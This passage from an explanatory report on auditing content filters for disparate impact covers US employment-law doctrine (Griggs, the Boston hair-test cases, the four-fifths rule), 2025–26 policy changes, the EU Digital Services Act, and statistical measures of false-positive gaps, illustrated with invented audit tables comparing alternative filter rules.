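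Alseelawi and Aljumaily will also run the whole test twice on each model and count a hypothesis as supported only if both runs find the effect. The second run guards against a fluke in the model's answers, but it uses the same items, so it can't correct for an unlucky choice of songs. Another auditor would have to repeat the plan with different artists to do that.

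## When a measured gap amounts to disparate impact

An audit may find that a filter wrongly flags more hip-hop songs than country songs, by a margin too large to be due to chance. That alone doesn't make the gap unfair, because the operator may have a good reason for the rule that causes it, and there may be no better rule. US employment law has dealt with this problem for more than fifty years, and auditors can use its method even where the law doesn't apply.

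### The three legal steps

The method goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case about the diploma requirement that excluded many Black employees. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

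Congress later put this kind of liability into the statute. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes it, a case that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity".
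3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The gap an auditor measures is evidence for the first step. The worker has to identify a particular practice at that step, so an auditor should too. If a music service uses both a blocklist and a toxicity classifier, the auditor can't tell from a gap in the blocked songs which of the two caused it, and needs to run each one separately.

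### The four-fifths rule

Software developers often use the four-fifths rule to decide whether a gap is large enough to matter. Four federal agencies introduced it in 1978, in guidelines on hiring tests. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers.

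The rule concerns selection rates, such as the share of applicants an employer hires. A filter selects works in two senses, since it passes some and flags others, and the choice can reverse the result. Here are both readings of the invented audit of novels from the start:

| | Gay protagonist | Straight protagonist | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | No |
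| Flagged | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | Yes |

Passing is the favourable outcome, like getting a job, so comparing pass rates is the more literal reading of the four-fifths rule. It is also very lenient. If the filter flags a share *f* of the comparison group, it breaks the rule only when it flags more than 20% + 0.8*f* of the other group. A filter could flag a fifth of the novels with gay protagonists and none of the others and still satisfy the rule. Comparing flag rates is too sensitive, because a single flag in one group and none in the other breaks the rule. In Yu and colleagues' study of restricted books, the ratio of refusal rates was nine, while the ratio of answer rates was 0.999.

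The same ambiguity arose in a case about the Boston police department's use of hair samples to test for drugs. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 on white ones (0.3%). The positive rate was nearly five times as high for Black officers and cadets, but the ratio of pass rates was 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, called both "one percentage point" and "five times more likely" unhelpful. It asked instead whether chance could explain the difference, and found that it almost certainly couldn't.

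The city argued that the gap was too small to matter under the four-fifths rule. The First Circuit rejected this, partly because nobody has a principled way to say how large a gap must be. The judges also reasoned that the later steps would eliminate trivial cases, since it is hard to prove that an alternative would shrink a gap that is already tiny. But some courts also ask whether the difference is large enough to be meaningful, according to Raghavan and Kim in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Even so, courts have generally declined to make four-fifths the test, so a developer who meets it hasn't necessarily complied with the law.

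The city also objected that the results weren't independent because many of the same officers took the test in several years. The design effect measures this problem. The court set the objection aside because the city had barely developed it. A company defending its filter could make the same argument about an audit with ten songs per artist, and might develop it more fully.

### Justification and alternatives in the Boston case

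The case returned to the First Circuit two years later, and in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) the court held that the hair test met the second step. The officers' experts argued that cocaine in the environment could contaminate hair, and that Black people's hair was more likely to retain it. But nobody disputed the negative results, which covered more than 98% of each group. Even if all 85 positives had been wrong, which the officers didn't claim, 99.4% of the results would have been right.

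If overall accuracy were enough to justify a filter, one that flags very little could easily be justified even if most of its flags were mistakes. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak defence against a complaint about false positives. It is evidence about whether the filter serves a purpose, but the complaint is that the filter wrongly blocks people's work.

The officers did better at the third step. They proposed keeping the hair test for everyone and giving only those who tested positive a series of random urine tests before any punishment. The cheap first test would still clear nearly all officers, and some of the wrongly accused would keep their jobs. The First Circuit decided that a jury could find this equally effective and less harmful to Black officers. The department already used urine tests to monitor officers it had suspended, which made it harder to argue that such tests were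 unreliable. After a 2018 trial and mediation, the city settled for $2.6 million, according to GBH's *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023).

A music service could do much the same by having a person review every song its filter flags. Mason City staff did a version of this when they checked the books ChatGPT had flagged.

### US law in late 2026

The federal government has since turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order whose stated goal is to end this kind of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the order directed agencies to make enforcement a low priority. It also directed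 the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate impact rules under Title VI, which covers racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

The Justice Department changed its Title VI rules in December 2025 without inviting public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported a similar step by the Transportation Department in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported another in July. The Education Department's change matters most for school libraries because the department will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

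In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, also concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid being held liable. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results itself violated Title VII.

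The office reads the law as prohibiting a practice only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid purpose. This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court ruled against Duke Power despite the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The office replies that Duke Power had a history of segregation, so there was at least a serious risk that it intended to discriminate.

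The opinion guides federal agencies, but it doesn't repeal the statute or bind the courts. Employers can still be liable under Title VII and under state and local laws, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, reported in September that fourteen state attorneys general had promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action, with effect from January 2027.

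The third step matters on either reading. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an employer's refusal of an equally good alternative with less disparate impact is grounds to suspect intent to discriminate. An auditor who finds such an alternative therefore has useful evidence.

### Whether these laws cover a novel or a song

US civil rights law may well not cover the filtering of songs, books and films. Title VII protects workers and job applicants, not a novelist whose book a chatbot refuses to discuss. Title VI protects people in federally funded programmes, which include most public schools, but even under the old disparate-impact rules a complaint would have had to concern harm to students rather than to books. US law also gives online services broad protection when they remove material they consider objectionable. Most audits of filters can therefore support a claim of disparate impact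 only in the everyday sense of the term.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to some filters more directly. It requires platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks of their services at least once a year. The assessment must cover risks to freedom of expression and to the right not to suffer discrimination, including how the companies' moderation systems contribute to them. The companies must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks. They must also publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language.

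The act sets no numerical limit for a gap between groups, and a figure for English or German wouldn't show how a filter treats a dialect or a genre. The act's duties don't cover a school that scans its own library or a developer who filters text for training. An audit of songs could still help a large platform assess its risks, or help outsiders challenge that assessment.

### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

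Many of the tests in earlier sections change one feature and hold the others fixed. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised the thinking behind such tests in a 2019 article named after Eddie Murphy, who once played a white man in a comedy sketch to see how differently people would treat him. The usual account defines discrimination as the effect of changing only someone's race, as if race were a pill that some people had taken.

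Kohler-Hausmann argued that researchers can't change a person's race while keeping everything else equal. Being Black in America consists largely of a history, a social position and the meanings other people attach to both. If researchers remove these, they are left with skin colour, which doesn't explain why anyone discriminates. If they keep some of them, they have to decide which belong to race. She argued that this decision requires a view about what makes the treatment unfair, which can't come from the statistics.

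The objection is serious for audits of whole works. Nobody can produce a version of *Beloved* that differs only in having white characters. An auditor who matches novels on dialect has already excluded dialect from what the audit measures, so over-adjusting for vocabulary can hide a gap.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection has less force against a test that changes only an artist's name. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study perceived race, which an experimenter can change. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has since pointed out that many experiments on discrimination manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. If a filter flags the same lyrics more often under one name than another, it has reacted to the name, whatever race is. The objection still applies when the auditor interprets the result, because the auditor has to know what the names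 mean to people before calling the reaction racial.

The third legal step largely avoids the problem because it compares two filter rules on the same works. The auditor doesn't have to imagine a rap song without its connection to Black Americans, but must still decide which songs belong to which group and which should pass.

### How many false positives a provider may accept

Providers often defend a strict filter on the ground that missing something dangerous is worse than blocking something harmless. The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose missing a harmful text is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging an acceptable one, and *p* is the probability that a text is harmful. Flagging it is the better choice when *p* × *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

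*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If missing a harmful text is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the provider should flag texts that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. A provider that considers it very bad to miss instructions for suicide will therefore block a lot of harmless text, and it seems right to accept that.

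But the value of *c* depends on the material. Letting through a shooting in a television script does little obvious harm, so a low threshold there needs a different justification. Mahomed and colleagues found that OpenAI's older moderation endpoint flagged instructions for self-harm at far lower scores than violence. The scores may not be true probabilities, but the difference is in the direction the formula implies. An auditor should ask for the reasoning behind each category's threshold, since concern about suicide can't justify false positives for swearing.

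More false positives don't always make a filter safer. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged far fewer of the ToxiGen statements than Google's did, and it also missed slightly fewer of the hateful ones. Changing one filter's threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, but a better filter can reduce both.

The people who suffer from a filter's false positives may also be the people it is meant to protect. A looser filter might stop blocking gay users' jokes but also let through more abuse aimed at gay users. An auditor should therefore report the harmful content a filter misses both in total and by the group it targets.

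### Whether error rates should be equal

Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful works and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones in both of two groups. One group has more harmful works than the other:

| | Harmful works caught | Acceptable works wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 of 300 (80%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 77% |
| Group B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 47% |

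The error rates are equal, but a flag on a work from group B is much less reliable. Someone who wanted flags to mean the same thing for both groups could call this filter unfair to group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two aims conflict. If *h* is the share of a group's works that are harmful, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *t* the share of harmful works caught, then

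false positive rate = *h*/(1 − *h*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If the share of harmful works (*h*) differs between the groups, a filter whose flags are equally reliable (*v*) and which catches the same share of harmful works (*t*) in both groups must have different false positive rates. To make flags 77% reliable in group B while still catching 80% of its harmful works, the filter would have to lower that group's false positive rate to 2.6%. The disparity ratio of A to B would then be 3.9.

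When every song in an audit should pass, the false positive rate is the natural measure because it shows how often the filter flags songs by performers who have done nothing wrong. The share of flags that are correct matters more to a moderator deciding how far to trust them, but an audit with no harmful songs can't measure that share.

Defenders of a filter can also reply that acceptable hip-hop songs may be borderline more often than acceptable songs in other genres. Jung and colleagues' method addresses this by comparing cases with similar estimated risk, provided the estimates aren't themselves biased.

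Equal false positive rates are also a poor target for a developer. The easiest way to reach them is to flag more acceptable country songs, which helps nobody. Setting a higher threshold for hip-hop would also work, but two songs with the same score could then get different verdicts because of their genre. In employment, the 1991 law forbids different cut-off scores by race. Raghavan and Kim warn that developers who build a model to pass a statistical test may never find out why the disparity arose. An unequal false positive rate is better used as a reason to look for the cause.

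### Testing an alternative

To test an alternative, an auditor needs a set of works that should be flagged, which age ratings can't supply, as well as the set that should pass. Suppose readers have approved 400 hip-hop songs and 400 country songs for thirteen-year-olds, and have agreed that 400 other songs should be blocked. The current filter flags any song that scores above 0.5. The auditor tries three changes on the same 1,200 songs, with these invented results:

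| Rule | Hip-hop wrongly flagged | Country wrongly flagged | Gap | Ratio | Harmful songs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold of 0.5 | 96 (24%) | 32 (8%) | 16 points | 3.0 | 40 (10%) |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 48 (12%) | 12 (3%) | 9 points | 4.0 | 88 (22%) |
| Reclaimed slurs masked before scoring | 64 (16%) | 32 (8%) | 8 points | 2.0 | 52 (13%) |
| A person reviews every flag | 40 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 5 points | 2.0 | 44 (11%) |

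Raising the threshold halves the wrong flags on hip-hop, but the filter then misses more than twice as many harmful songs. It also narrows the gap in percentage points while raising the ratio, so an auditor could present the change as an improvement by reporting only the gap, or as a setback by reporting only the ratio. Masking the slurs lowers the ratio and adds fewer misses, but an operator who has promised to block those words would reject it.

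Human review looks best here. Reviewers can only release songs the filter blocked, so they can't catch harmful songs it missed, and in this test they mistakenly released four harmful songs. The 95% confidence interval for the extra misses runs from about 0.3% to 2.5% of harmful songs. Human review is equally effective only if the extra misses stay within a limit the operator would tolerate, which it should state before seeing the results. Reviewers would also have to read 488 songs, which a school could manage but a chat service with millions of users probably couldn't, and courts consider cost.

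If the auditor tries many rules and reports the best one, that rule will look better than it is because of chance. A safer method is to choose the rule using half of the songs and test it on the other half, with different artists in each. The auditor can then give the operator the results and ask for a response. If the law covered songs, an operator who could afford the review but kept the old rule without giving a reason would be in much the same position as the Boston police.
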